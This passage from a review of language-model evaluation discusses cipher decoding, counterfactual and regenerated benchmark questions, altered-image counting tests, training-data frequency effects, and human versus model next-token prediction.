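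This argument was not made about the cipher experiments, but it applies to them because McCoy and colleagues mostly used plain prompts that asked for the answer. They reply that they claim only that one condition is harder than another. When they tried chain-of-thought prompting with GPT-4 on shift ciphers, accuracy rose substantially, but task frequency and output probability still affected it.

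The reply is a sound defense of the theory, but it helps less with choosing a system, because a gap that appears only under a prompt nobody would use has little practical importance. An evaluator should measure the gap with the prompts and tools that people will use. It would also help to know why writing out the steps fails to close the gap.

### Three influences on step-by-step decoding

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied this with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. They used seven-letter words of exactly two tokens each, so that token length did not vary. They sorted the words into five groups by probability, from common words such as "shrines" to strings such as "xcbrouw," and encoded them with every shift from 1 to 25.

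GPT-4 decoded nothing for most shifts when it had to answer at once. Its average accuracy rose to 32% when it wrote out the decoding letter by letter. Prabhakar and colleagues then replaced the letters with numbers, without changing the problem's structure, and GPT-4 was almost perfect. Millière and Rathkopf's warning is justified here because the plain cipher score greatly understated GPT-4's ability to carry out a shift.

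Prabhakar and colleagues identified three influences on GPT-4's accuracy when it decoded letters step by step. The first, which they call noisy reasoning, is that each small operation has some chance of going wrong, so larger shifts produce more errors. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25. The recovery makes sense if the model can go either way around the alphabet, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one.

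To see how this works, suppose that each one-place move succeeds with probability p. A shift of n needs at most min(n, 26 − n) moves per letter, so a seven-letter word comes out right with probability:

p^(7 × min(n, 26 − n))

A shift of 13 should be the hardest. If p were 0.99, a figure chosen for illustration, accuracy would be 81% at a shift of 3, 43% at 12, 40% at 13 and 93% at 25.

In fact, GPT-4's accuracy jumped at a shift of 13. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to memorization, the second influence, because 13 is such a common shift. Part of the jump may have another cause. They found that GPT-4 sometimes moved a letter forward instead of back by the required number of places. At a shift of 13, both directions lead to the same letter, so this mistake doesn't change the answer. But this mistake can't explain why GPT-4 so often gave the right answer for rot-13 after writing down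 the wrong steps.

The third influence was the probability of the answer. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable ones. The steps it wrote help explain this gap. The final answer should join the letters from the steps. If the steps give S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "staz," but a model may write "stay" because that is a far more probable word. The next table compares the steps with the final answers for 100 words in each column.

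| Steps and final answer | Shift 4, probable word | Shift 4, improbable word | Shift 13, probable word | Shift 13, improbable word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right, answer right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Steps right, answer wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Steps wrong, answer right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Steps wrong, answer wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |

With a shift of 4 and an improbable word, GPT-4 worked out every letter correctly in 21 cases but gave the wrong final answer in 14 of them. With a probable word, it more often made mistakes in the steps but still reached the right answer. Its bias towards probable text therefore helps on ordinary words and hurts on unusual ones. The 14 wrong answers are a good example of the interference that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

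The difference between the two shifts supports the case for memorization. Among probable words, the model reached the right answer after wrong steps 55 times with a shift of 13 and 34 times with a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for the more common shift, 13, the model can also go directly from the coded word to the answer, so it can be right even when its steps are wrong.

A logistic regression confirmed that answer probability, shift frequency and the number of moves each had a significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy. The probability of the coded input did not have a significant effect, which fits the weak results for inputs in the earlier experiments. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

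Writing out the steps improved accuracy despite these errors. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell back to roughly the level of an immediate answer. Mistakes in the worked example made little difference. A prompt can therefore greatly change the result by making the model write useful intermediate text, even if the prompt teaches the model nothing about the cipher.

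### A model trained to reason

All of these models had learned mainly from next-token prediction. OpenAI's o1 was a stronger test of the theory because OpenAI had also trained it with reinforcement learning to solve problems through a chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version, o1-preview, on some of their original tasks.

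o1-preview did much better than the earlier models, but output probability still affected its performance in all four tasks where this was tested. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Both scores were higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38. Until a model makes almost no errors on either kind of sentence, progress can make an ordinary test more misleading, because a score of 92% on probable sentences looks close to mastery even though the model fails on more than half of the improbable ones.

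Task frequency made little difference to o1-preview's scores across five pairs of common and rare tasks. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. For sorting, they used only words that begin with "i," so the model had to compare later letters. It then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. For ciphers, they compared shifts of 12 and 13 at each level of output probability. The model scored about the same on both shifts when the sentences were probable, but it scored higher on the more common shift, 13, in the two less probable groups.

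Both of the harder tests produced the predicted result. Making them harder was a reasonable check here, although making a test harder until a gap appears could also be a way of rescuing a theory. For a user, the main finding is that the gap had disappeared from the original versions, and performance on common and rare tasks no longer differed much unless the work was difficult in some other way.

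The number of tokens o1-preview used provided a second measure of difficulty, because OpenAI reported the length of o1's hidden chain of thought. In all four output-probability tasks, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but used far more tokens for the second-letter version. Accuracy scores would not reveal that difference, but a user who pays for each token would notice it. For three of the five task pairs, however, o1-preview used almost the same number of tokens on the common and rare versions.

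McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways that probability could still influence a reasoning model. It could bias the text as the model writes it, as in earlier models. It could also lead the model to choose, among possible chains of thought, one whose conclusion looks more plausible. They could not tell which was happening because they could not read the chains.

### Later models and code

Some visible chains of thought fit the second suggestion. Musawi and Lu tried QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on coded texts made of invented words. It frequently questioned its own decoding because the result was not English, and ran out of tokens without answering. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also questioned its decoding of the one such text they gave it, but the decoding was correct. It then failed all five attempts to encode the same text. The trial was small, and Musawi and Lu could not test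 R1 properly because its server was unstable.

More recently, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, reused Prabhakar and colleagues' cipher words to study ways of writing prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, decoded 98.4% of the words across all 25 shifts on its highest effort setting, which is strong evidence that it had a general method. But Chen and colleagues used only the most probable group of words, so they didn't test how o3-mini would do on less probable ones. With a different prompt, the same model scored 24.6% on the same task, which they attribute to answers in the wrong format.

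Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured models' preferences among shifts without testing accuracy. They gave random strings of letters to three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families and recorded the probability each assigned to every possible shift. Random letters contain no clue to the shift, so a neutral model would give every shift the same probability. All three favored some shifts over others, but their patterns of preference differed. Evaluators should therefore be careful about predicting one model's weaknesses from another's, even when both learned from similar text.

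Running code changes the results more than any prompt does. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a program for the cipher and also to state the answer. The stated answers were no better than with other prompts and were still worse for invented words than for English. But when the researchers ran the programs, every one produced the correct output for every kind of text and every shift. A system that can run its own code should therefore show little or no effect of output probability on this task if it writes a program. An evaluator has to test whether it does.

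Nobody appears to have published a test of the leading models of 2026 that uses the original design, with or without code tools, so it is unknown whether output probability still affects their accuracy. Given the results for o1-preview and o3-mini, any remaining effect on short ciphers is probably smaller than it was for GPT-4, but those results are not evidence about longer or harder tasks.

### How much ciphers matter

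These tasks have little use in themselves, but McCoy and colleagues conclude from the results that people should be careful with tasks that are rare in the training text and tasks whose correct answer may be improbable text.

The second warning could apply to ordinary work. Someone who asks a model to copy out an old letter, or to make one small change to a contract, needs the unusual words to stay as they are. If the model replaces one with a more common word, the text will still read well, so the error may go unnoticed. The cipher experiments give a good reason to test for this, but they don't show how often it happens in such work. Copying is much easier than decoding, so the effect is probably smaller there.

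## Experiments that change familiar benchmark questions

Few people need to decode a cipher, so a weakness there may not matter to them. Other researchers have started from benchmarks that people already rely on. They keep the skill that the benchmark is meant to test, change whatever made its questions familiar, and compare a model's scores on the two versions. The scores should be about the same if the model has the skill, and lower on the altered version if it has mostly learned the usual questions and answers. This is the most direct comparison between a standard benchmark and a training-derived test, because it uses the same model for both.

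In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 is 81. The altered version has the same digits but is in base 9, where we carry at nine instead of ten. Five plus six is eleven, or one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82. A model that relies on its memory of ordinary sums will answer 81.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks of this kind, which they call counterfactual. They treat a task as a function f_w from an input x to an output y under conditions w. A normal test set has new inputs but keeps the usual conditions. Wu and colleagues changed the conditions and explained the change in the prompt.

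The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on four of the tasks when the prompt encouraged it to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% |
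| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability to apply the rules from the new starting position.

A model might fail because it misunderstood the new conditions, so Wu and colleagues checked for this with a simpler question. In base 9, they asked for the number that comes after a given one, and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. On the chess task, it always correctly located the knights and bishops. Misunderstanding can therefore explain only a small part of these gaps. It is a more serious problem for the weaker models, which often failed the simpler questions too.

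The standard versions still gave useful information, since models that did better on them usually did better on the changed versions, and Wu and colleagues warn against dismissing ordinary tests. An exception was a task in which models had to turn compass directions into coordinates. GPT-4 scored 98% with the usual directions and 9% when Wu and colleagues rotated them by 180 degrees, while Google's PaLM-2 scored 84% and 91% respectively. Someone who chose between the two models on the standard version would have picked the one that did far worse on the rotated version.

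With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. The first score is therefore a fair estimate of what a user would get without examples, but it understates what GPT-4 could do with them.

### Are the altered questions harder?

The main objection to these experiments is that a changed question may simply be harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. Another of their tasks was to find a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

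Wu and colleagues did not test people. They suspect that people would also do worse under time pressure but could adapt given enough time.

Their arithmetic results answer the objection better. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 56.5% in base 11, although base 16 adds six digits to the usual ten and base 11 adds only one. It also did better in base 8 than in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so these results fit an explanation based on frequency better than one based on difficulty. They don't show how much of the gap between base 9 and base 10 comes from frequency and how much from difficulty.

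### Newly written problems

Another approach is to keep the rules and write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. They paid people to write similar problems without help from language models. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers disagreed. They also matched the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K. The resulting set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, which they kept private.

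Zhang and colleagues tested people to check whether GSM1k was as hard as GSM8K. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. When another group saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets. A lower score on GSM1k is therefore unlikely to mean that its problems are harder.

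The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models did consistently worse on the new problems, which suggests that their GSM8K scores were inflated. But the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even the models with inflated scores could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of them.

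Contamination probably explains some of the inflation. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. But there were exceptions, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or kept the version of a model that did best on the benchmark.

GPT-4 did well on new problems of a familiar kind but badly when the rules of familiar problems were changed. The two experiments used different tasks and probably different versions of GPT-4, so the comparison is loose. Still, the results suggest that replacing a benchmark's questions with new ones can reveal memorized answers without showing whether the model depends on the usual rules.

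### Regenerated problems and sampling noise

Templates can produce new problems faster than writing them by hand. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. It also included harder versions with extra clauses, and a version called NoOp with a clause that should not affect the answer.

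These are some of the results:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the steps in their training data. This hypothesis is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's result, because its score fell by only 0.1 percentage points when the names and numbers changed. The results with extra clauses are also weak evidence for the hypothesis, because extra clauses make a problem longer and harder for anyone.

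The most detailed criticism came from Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They pointed out that a score on 100 questions is a noisy measurement. If a model has probability p of getting each of N questions right, independently of the others, the number of correct answers has variance:

N × p × (1 − p)

For Phi-3.5-mini, with 88 correct answers out of 100, this gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Their method produces a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes the model's score of 82.1% on the regenerated problems.

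Ivanova and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the regenerated problems and one did better. Two of these four results are doubtful because of a possible copying error in Mirzadeh and colleagues' table. The table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version exactly the same score on the regenerated problems, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version also have identical scores on the regenerated problems.

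The 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop, so a non-significant result doesn't rule one out. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a decline (p = 0.047) when they tested the largest recent model from each of seven families together. With the smallest model from each family, the p-value was 0.078, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

They also argued that the new problems have harder arithmetic. One original problem had a total of 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template.

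In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a model that truly understood a problem would get it right every time, whatever names appeared in it, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. But Gemma2-9b failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved. The researchers accepted that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly.

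This reply defends a claim about understanding, but an evaluator wants to know whether the original benchmark gave too high a score. A model that makes occasional mistakes on both versions is unreliable, but its score on the original benchmark already reflects those mistakes. On this question, Ivanova and colleagues have the better argument.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply more strongly to the arithmetic objection by checking the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote down. They found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the regenerated problems. If a problem takes four calculations and any mistake spoils the answer, these rates would produce scores of 95.7% and 93.4%, a gap of about two points. The model's score actually dropped by eight points. Larger numbers probably explain some of this model's decline, but not all of it.

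### A clause that should make no difference

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse with them. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

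Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included similar remarks that did call for subtraction. But people usually mention a detail for a reason, so a model might also treat the clause as meant to change the answer.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the NoOp problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant clauses for 945 problems. Across all 945 problems, the drop in accuracy was almost the same as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later been counted as two-pointers. On the 117 problems that remained, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not distinguishable from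 zero.

This is good but inconclusive evidence that ambiguous questions caused much of the drop. A language model that found a clause misleading might well label it as relevant, so the filter could have removed the questions that expose the weakness. Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses, and the two models often disagreed. One kept 12% of them and the other 36%, though the drop was close to zero with either selection. The original kiwi problem also seems clear enough, since small kiwis still count towards the total. Neither experiment compared the models with people, which would be the obvious way to find out which clauses are ambiguous.

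### Newer tests of the same kind

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* suggests that irrelevant details in school mathematics questions no longer affect strong models much, as long as the question is clear. There is less evidence on how well these models handle changed rules, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of Wu and colleagues' full set of tasks on the leading models of 2026.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models after reinforcement learning, one with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and one with 3 billion. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on a balanced set of ordinary problems to 41.2% on problems with rules that contradicted what it had learned, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Reinforcement learning had not removed the weakness in these models, but they are far smaller than the leading ones.

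*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a check for memorized problems: delete the question and leave only the information before it. Some models still gave the answer to the missing question, with the same reasoning as on the full problem. One correct answer doesn't prove memorization, because a person could sometimes guess what a word problem was going to ask, but a high score across many such problems is suspicious.

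A published set of altered questions can also end up in training data. *MatheMagic* (2025) addresses this by automatically generating new mathematical rules and giving the model examples of each rule in the prompt. The model has to infer the rule before it can apply it, so a low score could come from trouble with either step.

### Counting legs and stripes

The largest gap between familiar and altered questions comes from images. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that accept images and text: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The models were first shown 66 ordinary images of subjects such as animals, logos and flags. All five identified every subject and answered every counting question correctly.

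Vo and colleagues then altered the pictures. They gave birds a third leg, for example, and added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. A model that relied on its memory of the logo would wrongly answer three. The models averaged 17.05% accuracy across all seven kinds of altered image. They correctly counted the legs of 1.01% of the altered birds and 2.50% of the altered mammals.

In 75.70% of cases, the models gave the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or, in some tests, from the rest of the image. If the models had failed to see the images clearly, their wrong answers would have varied more. Accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points when the researchers added the subject's name to the picture, and nearly doubled when they removed the background. Both results suggest that recognizing the subject made the models less likely to count.

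The altered pictures are probably not much harder for people, since counting three legs takes little more effort than counting two. People also checked every generated image and rejected any that were unclear. But memory of famous subjects can't fully explain the models' errors. Vo and colleagues also made grids of shapes that had never existed before, with one cell that broke the pattern, and the models often answered as if that cell matched its neighbors. Evaluators who looked only for facts common in the training data would have missed these errors.

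On a subset of the questions, average accuracy rose to about 40% as the models used more tokens to reason, then declined. Developers have since released successors to all five models, so these scores may not apply to current systems.

The perfect scores on the ordinary pictures could not show whether a model was counting, because it can say that a chicken has two legs without looking at them. More pictures of ordinary chickens would not have helped. This matters in practice because people often count things to find exceptions. Someone who uses a model to check product photographs for missing screws already knows how many there should be, and needs the model to detect when the number is wrong.

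## Training-data counts and prediction loss

The experiments with altered questions mostly relied on a reasonable guess about what models had seen often, such as chickens with two legs. When the training text is public, researchers can instead count how often something appears and check whether accuracy rises with the count. They can also score a model on next-token prediction, the task it was pre-trained on.

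### Famous and obscure birthdays

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the birthdays of 400 public figures, split into four groups of 100 by how often each name appeared in a 3.6-billion-word sample of C4. Names in the top group appeared at least 2,000 times, and names in the bottom group appeared 5 to 19 times. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the top group and 23% of the bottom group. GPT-3.5 did so for 99% of the top group and 9% of the bottom group.

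The four groups shared the same set of birth dates, so the difference can't be due to some dates being more probable answers than others. Every date was on Wikipedia, but these versions of the models could not look anything up. McCoy and colleagues remark that the result is obvious given how a language model works, though it would surprise anyone who imagines the model searching the internet. An evaluator who tested only celebrities would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 knew people's birthdays in general.

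*Head-to-Tail* (2023) also found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from popular subjects to obscure ones, but even for the most popular group, GPT-4 answered only 48% of general-knowledge questions correctly. This may be because people write down a singer's birthday much more often than most other facts about her. If so, we should count how often the fact itself appears in the training data, not just how often the name does.

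### How to count a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They used software that recognizes different names for the same person or place, and running it on 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.

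The counts are rough because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents; 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) used a stricter rule that requires both names to appear in the same sentence.

Tasks are harder to count than facts because people can phrase them in many ways. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) estimated how often a model had practiced comparing numbers by searching for phrases of the form "it has increased from x to." The count is a lower bound because the search misses every other wording.

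The choice of what to count can change the result. When Kandpal and colleagues looked only at subject-answer pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer rose with the number of documents that mentioned just the subject or just the answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) measured how well a simple linear formula could reproduce the recall of a type of fact by OLMo 3 7B, a recent model with public training data. This measure had a correlation of 0.57 with mentions of the answer, 0.46 with mentions of the pair and 0.14 with mentions of the subject. The two findings don't conflict, because the second concerns the model's internals rather than its accuracy, but evaluators should not assume that one kind of count will work for every purpose.

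Kandpal and colleagues found a strong relationship between their own count and accuracy. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The questions came from TriviaQA, a standard benchmark that mostly asks about facts found in 100 to 100,000 documents, so a model's overall score on it is a poor measure of how well the model knows rarer facts. Kandpal and colleagues found this weakness by sorting the existing questions by count, without writing new ones.

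### Are rare facts harder for other reasons?

Accuracy could rise with the count even if the count had no effect, because questions about obscure things might be harder for other reasons. Kandpal and colleagues checked this in two ways.

The first check was how well people did on Natural Questions, another benchmark. People did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. However, these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The result shows that the questions about rare facts were not confusing or badly written, but not that the facts were equally easy to remember.

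The second check is more convincing. Kandpal and colleagues chose trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document in C4 that mentioned both names, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had many documents before the deletion. Its results changed little on questions that had few, because the original model usually failed those too. The deleted documents made up about 30% of C4, so the new model was slightly weaker overall, but that would not explain why it lost accuracy mainly on the well-documented questions.

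Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on such questions, though they give 10^15 in their introduction. The larger figure is several million times the size of BLOOM, and I would not rely on a straight line extended that far.

A simpler remedy is to give the model the relevant text. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the right Wikipedia paragraph, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports a similar result for nanochat, a small open model. On its own, nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. Adding a relevant passage to the prompt made accuracy rise more slowly with frequency.

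### Common and uncommon numbers

Arithmetic is a more surprising place to find an effect of frequency, because the same rule works for every number. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested models trained on the Pile and counted how often each number appears in it. They then ranked the numbers by frequency and calculated a performance gap:

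gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

The largest model, GPT-J-6B, multiplied numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it was right 35.9% of the time, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, its accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. The addition result better shows how an average score can mislead, because 88.2% looks like a reliable skill.

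Difficulty is a serious problem for this comparison because common numbers such as 2 and 10 are also easy to multiply by. Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. It is fairer to compare neighboring numbers. GPT-J-6B did more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less common in the Pile. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times, so the model had not simply failed to see them.

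When converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the model scored 99.6% with eight examples, and its accuracy no longer depended on how often a number appeared in the training data. In multiplication, the gap between frequent and rare numbers was still 73.3 points with sixteen examples.

### Watching a shortcut come and go

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, along with copies of the models saved during training. Researchers can therefore count what a model had been trained on by a given point and test what it could do at that point. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, used this to study how models answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is much larger, but the training text mentions France about three times as often.

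Chan and colleagues tested whether a model's answers followed the true sizes, the number of mentions in the training data, or the order of the names in the question. They used nine kinds of comparison and asked each in two directions, such as "larger" and "smaller." After 9 billion tokens of training, the number of mentions best predicted the 32-billion-parameter model's answers in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine "smaller" questions, where the more famous name is usually the wrong answer, so early knowledge alone does not explain the result.

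The shortcut didn't last. When comparing countries by area, the 32-billion-parameter model favored one position in the question for a time, then began to follow the true sizes after about 400 billion tokens. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions never got past favoring a position. Testing those smaller models only for a bias towards famous names would have missed their main fault, which swapping the order of the names would reveal.

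To test whether the training text caused the early shortcut, Chan and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 163 million parameters, on text they had selected so that every country appeared about equally often. These models had a much weaker preference for frequent names and learned the comparison sooner. Selecting the text this way also changed its topics, which may also have affected the results. Chan and colleagues don't claim to have shown what caused the shortcut in the large models.

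In their data, countries that people write about more tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model that used the shortcut of always choosing the more famous country would therefore do better than chance on an ordinary test of randomly chosen pairs. A test can distinguish the shortcut from the skill by using pairs like France and Brazil, in which the more famous country is the smaller one.

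### When the training text is secret

GPT-4's training data is secret, so McCoy and colleagues used C4 as a proxy. Some evidence supports this approach for facts. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their document counts in five public collections of text and found that facts rare in one collection were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

This agreement doesn't extend to other data a company might train on, such as licensed books, problems the developer generated or examples used in post-training, because a proxy made of public web pages can't account for them. If a model does well on something rare in C4, we can't tell from the count whether it learned a general rule or its developer trained it on that very thing.

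### Loss and perplexity

Prediction loss measures how well a model does its pre-training task, predicting text, on text it hasn't seen. Using it therefore doesn't require a theory about which words or facts matter for a task, as counting them in the training data does.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ p over all N tokens, and perplexity is 2 raised to that power:

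L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p

perplexity = 2^L

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The individual losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would have the same perplexity. If the model had given the last token a probability of only 1/1,024, that one token would have raised the average loss to 4.3 bits and the perplexity to about 20.

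### People against language models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on this task in two experiments, both using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

In the first experiment, 60 people worked through passages one token at a time, guessing each token and then seeing the right answer. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right, compared with 56% for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

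People are not used to working with tokens, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. However, they also cite Goldstein and colleagues (2022), who found that on a podcast transcript, a group of 50 people had a top-guess accuracy of 28%, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

A person's top guess doesn't show the probabilities they would give to other tokens, so the second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Since nobody can write down a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens, 54 participants read a passage and saw two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small. They rated how likely a given token was to be the real one, choosing from eleven probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%.

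These answers give ratios between probabilities. Let h(y) be the probability that a person gives the real token y, and let r(x, y) be h(x)/h(y) for any token x. Because all the probabilities add up to 1:

h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

If there were only three tokens and a person thought the real one was twice as likely as each of the others, the ratios would be 1, 0.5 and 0.5. They add up to 2, so the person's probability for the real token is 1/2. With 50,000 tokens, Shlegeris and colleagues couldn't ask about every ratio, so they asked about a small sample that GPT-2 small generated and corrected for how often it generates each token. They also designed the scoring so that participants had no reason to guess which token a model would write.

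People's estimated perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The paper's summary says people did worse than GPT-2-large, but the models it lists for this experiment are GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and a tiny model trained for comparison.

The exact human figure deserves little weight because the method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, it covers only 120 choices of token, and some participants found the scoring confusing. People who are bad at stating probabilities would score poorly even if they predicted text well. But the gap between people and the models was much larger than 0.5 bits, the largest error Shlegeris and colleagues found when they checked the method on models whose true loss they knew. Together with the first experiment, this is reasonable evidence that small models predict web text better than people do.

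GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting text, the task it was trained on, but tests built around human abilities would not have revealed this because it wrote less coherently than people. To predict well, a model has to spread its probability over every continuation that someone might have written, whereas a writer needs only one good continuation. Prediction also benefits from knowing rare names and the conventions of particular websites. A model with a low loss can therefore still write badly, and the loss doesn't show whether the model can do any particular job.

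### Compression and benchmark scores

Loss may still be useful for comparing models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* with 31 public models and 12 standard benchmarks. They describe loss in terms of compression, because a program can use a model's predictions to store text in less space. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions produce a smaller file.

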